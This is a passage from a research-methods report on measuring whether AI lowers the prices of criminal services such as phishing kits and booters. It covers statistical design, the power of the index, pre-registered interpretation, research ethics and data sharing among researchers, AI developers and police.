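A more informative check is to calculate how large a difference in trends would change the conclusion. Suppose that, before the release, the log price of exposed services drifted by at most 0.04 a quarter relative to comparison services. Over a year, that drift could account for 0.16 of the estimated 0.357 fall in the log price. The remaining 0.197 corresponds to a price fall of 18% instead of 30%.

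AI may also affect the comparison services. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) shows that the method then measures only the difference between the effects on the two groups. If AI lowers both groups' prices by 20%, the estimate is zero. If AI lowers kit prices by 20% but increases fraud enough to raise phone-farm prices by 10%, the estimate is a 27% fall, because 0.8/1.1 is about 0.73.

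The team could look for such spillovers by using two comparison groups, one made up of services that the same fraudsters buy, such as SIM card rental, and one made up of services with different customers, such as stolen streaming accounts. If the two groups produced very different estimates, at least one would be a poor comparison, though similar estimates would not prove that both were good.

### When there is no single release date

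Using the variable Aₜ means assuming that AI starts to matter in a single month. This is unrealistic because adoption is slow and new models are released often. The team could estimate a separate effect for each month after a release, but the estimates for later months would combine the effects of several models.

Aₜ could instead be a capability score, such as the best result any available model had achieved by that month on a fixed set of tasks. Then β is the price change for each additional point. But if capability rises steadily, any steady drift in prices between the two groups of services will look like an effect of AI.

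Scoring AI models separately on different skills would help. If image generation improved suddenly while programming did not, forged photographs should become cheaper before malware does. A general trend in desk work would not easily explain that pattern.

The team could instead measure adoption, for example as the share of vendors in each service who show signs of using AI. This accounts directly for slow adoption, but vendors choose when to adopt. If falling prices push vendors to cut costs with AI, adoption will follow the price fall instead of causing it. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) also explains that comparing different levels of a treatment requires a stronger version of parallel trends. Here, prices in services with little AI use must change as prices in heavy-use services would have if those services had used equally little AI. The usual checks on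 earlier trends can't confirm this.

Skill-specific capability is probably better for the main estimate, because criminals' prices can hardly influence what the best models can do. Measured adoption would be a useful check. If prices fell in services whose vendors barely used AI, the cause would more likely be something else, or customers doing the work themselves.

### The smallest fall the index could detect

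An index might show no effect simply because it has too few listings. Before collecting data, the team should calculate the smallest effect the index is likely to detect. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (Schochet, 2021) gives the general formula, which multiplies the standard error of the estimate by a factor that depends on the chosen error rates.

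Suppose a team collects 200 listings for exposed services before the release and 200 after, and the same numbers for comparison services. Log prices have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each of these four groups, so roughly two-thirds of listings cost between 0.45 and 2.2 times their group's typical price. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (5% significance).

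The variance of each group's average is 0.8² / 200 = 0.0032. The estimate combines four independent averages, so their variances add up:

standard error = √(4 × 0.0032) = 0.113.

The factor for these error rates is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The smallest detectable change in log price is therefore 2.80 × 0.113 = 0.317, and

1 − e^(−0.317) = 27%.

This calculation treats all 800 listings as independent. In reality, one vendor's adverts tend to be cheap or expensive together. Suppose each vendor posts ten listings and the errors of any two correlate at 0.5. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, gives the standard correction for repeated measurements, known as the design effect:

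1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5.

The variance is 5.5 times as large, so 200 listings carry as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.113 × √5.5 = 0.265, and the smallest detectable change rises to 2.80 × 0.265 = 0.743, which corresponds to a 52% fall in prices.

The second calculation still assumes that the 20 vendors in each group are independent of one another and of those in the other groups. Reselling violates this assumption because one supplier's price can affect many shops. When Vu and colleagues logged automated requests for attacks from seized booters, ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the sessions.

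Following the same vendors before and after would improve precision, since each vendor's usual price level would cancel out. If all 20 exposed and all 20 comparison vendors stayed, and the correlation came entirely from those stable price levels, the smallest detectable price fall would shrink from 52% to 20%. If only half of them stayed, it would be 27%. But this method leaves out newcomers, whom AI may help most. The team should report both the estimate for surviving vendors and the less precise one for the whole market.

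More listings can't solve every problem, because AI exposure varies between services and not between adverts for one service. Suppose each service's log price also drifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. Even with unlimited listings, the smallest detectable fall depends on the number of services:

| Services in each group | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 30% |
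| 10 | 18% |

Adding a tenth service may therefore help more than adding thousands of adverts for the first nine. More months of data help only if they add new information, since twelve monthly copies of an unchanged advert are not twelve independent prices.

Evidence from lawful freelance work suggests that the effects could well be small. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, reports that freelancers in exposed writing services earned 5% less per month after ChatGPT's release and got 2% fewer jobs. Detecting a 5% price fall would take about 7,600 independent listings in each of the four groups. Quantities may change more than prices, so sales data could reveal an effect that price data miss. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 21% fall in postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, compared with more manual work.

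### Converting the price effect into attack cost

In the invented phishing campaign, the kit and the writing cost $300 of the $1,100 total, or 27%. If the index showed that AI had cut the price of both by 30%, the fraudster would save $90, or 8% of the attack cost. With a standard error of 0.113, the 95% interval for the price fall runs from 13% to 44%, so the saving would be between $38 and $132.

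The calculation also depends on the value of the fraudster's own time, assumed here to be $300. The table uses an assumed price fall of exactly 30%. Its last column also uses an assumed pass-through of one half, so vendors saved $180 and passed on $90 of that.

| Own time saved | Fraudster's saving | Combined saving of fraudster and vendors |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90 (8%) | $180 (16%) |
| A quarter | $165 (15%) | $255 (23%) |
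| Half | $240 (22%) | $330 (30%) |

With full pass-through, the combined saving would equal the fraudster's. With statistical uncertainty included, the fraudster's saving could be from 3% to 26% of the attack cost, and the combined saving could be as high as 38%. The fraudster's saving is relevant for predicting how many more campaigns fraudsters will run, while the combined saving is closer to the total uplift.

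Most of this range comes from things the index doesn't measure. A controlled trial that timed people doing the same tasks with and without a model would narrow the range for labour. Leaked vendor accounts from before and after a model release would help estimate pass-through. For a team with a limited budget, either might be more useful than collecting another thousand prices.

### Deciding in advance what would count

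Almost any price change can be explained in terms of AI after the fact, so the team should publish how it will interpret each pattern before it sees the results. In this table, prices are adjusted for quality and all changes are relative to comparison services.

| Price | Sales | Quality | Vendor churn | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rise | Steady or better | More newcomers who stay | For uplift: vendors can produce the service more cheaply |
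| Falls | Fall | Steady | Established vendors leave | For uplift only if attacks stay as common, which suggests that buyers do the work themselves |
| Steady | Rise | Steady or better | More newcomers who stay | Inconclusive without direct evidence of AI use |
| Steady, though list prices fall | Steady | Worse | Many newcomers who soon leave | Against uplift: buyers pay less for worse goods |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Against a large effect in this market, if the estimate is precise enough |
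| Rises | Fall | Any | Vendors leave | Inconclusive: check for arrests and closed venues |

Something like the second pattern has already occurred in the legitimate freelance market. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found that demand for types of work exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release. The supply of freelancers fell by less, so more of them bid for each job.

The rules also need numerical thresholds. For example, the team might count a pattern in favour of uplift only if prices fall by at least 15% and the 95% interval excludes zero. For a pattern to count against a large effect, the interval would have to exclude a fall of 15% or more. An estimate close to zero isn't enough, because the interval around it could still include a large fall. With a standard error of 0.113, an estimate of exactly zero would be compatible with a fall of up to 20%, and with 0.265, a fall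 of up to 41%. The standard error would have to be below about 0.083 for an estimate of zero to rule out a 15% fall.

Even a very precise result against uplift would apply only to the services in the index, not to attackers' private use of models.

The team may sometimes need to depart from its rules. Zhu's plan would have kept the August prices, but Zhu dropped them after seeing how the change of source had affected the data. Zhu explained the decision and published the result with and without those prices, which is the right approach when a rule turns out to be wrong.

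### Law and ethics

Testing quality is the riskiest part of the project, because test purchases pay criminals. Spending $50 a month with each of 40 vendors would give them $24,000 a year. The team should first look for free trials, samples from seized equipment and results that police already have. Before the booter takedowns that Vu and colleagues studied, police made test purchases to check whether the services were credible targets. If researchers must buy something, they should set a spending limit, choose harmless goods and test them only on systems they own or have the owner's permission to use.

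Observing a market can cost money too. Jeannot and colleagues paid a $200 registration fee to read restricted sections of a forum. They did not trade or contact members, but a review board should still count such a fee as a payment to the forum's operators.

An institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research at a university or similar body, should approve the plan before collection starts. The team also needs separate legal advice, because buying malware or stolen logins may be a crime even for research the board has approved, depending on the country and the goods. Purchases also risk violating sanctions. Vendors' identities are often unknown, and American sanctions can apply even when the payer doesn't know who is receiving the money. The US Treasury sanctioned Genesis Market in April 2023.

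The index doesn't need victims' data. Researchers can record the price of a stolen login without opening it, and should never test whether one works. If they come across victims' details by accident, they should keep as little as possible and follow a plan agreed with the review board for warning the victims through police or the affected company.

Forum members also have some claim to privacy, and not all of them are criminals. Vu and colleagues collected only public posts. They did not ask members for consent, because sending thousands of messages could have looked like spam. They paraphrased quotations and did not name the booters, partly to avoid sending them customers. For similar reasons, a public index should report averages and ranges after a delay, and never identify the cheapest reliable vendor.

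Sharing an archive reduces costs and means fewer people have to enter these markets. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares its data with researchers under a licence and handles requests for the booter data that Vu's team collected. Some of the team's other data came from a security company, which outsiders have to ask separately. An index team should agree on access for other researchers at the start, since few people will believe a result that nobody else can check.

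### Who could supply the evidence

| Contributor | Best contribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Consistent prices, quality tests and links between vendors' names | They see few private sales |
| AI developers | Which criminal tasks people use models for, and how long accounts last before a ban | They see only their own services, and not open-weight models run elsewhere |
| Police | Transaction prices, customer numbers and signs of AI use on seized computers | Their cases may be unusual and can take years to become public |
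| Payment tracers | The number and size of payments to known vendors | They miss unknown addresses and may not know what the buyer received |

These contributors could share monthly totals for each service without exchanging raw records. For example, researchers might find that the price of phishing kits had fallen by 30%. Payment tracers could then report whether payments had risen, and AI developers could report whether more people had tried to build kits with their models. Police could later use a seized database to check whether the discount from list prices had changed.

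The organisations would have to use the same definitions and dates. Payment tracers should also publish totals for a fixed set of addresses, so that finding more vendors' addresses doesn't look like market growth. AI developers should report how many accounts they examined as well as how many they banned, because a larger investigation team would find more misuse.

Police could also help to remove fake vendors from the index. Before the December 2022 takedowns, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booter websites to warn potential customers and make them distrust the market. Researchers who didn't know about these sites could have counted them as new sellers. Police can't reveal such an operation while it is running, but they could identify the fake listings afterwards so the team could revise the index.
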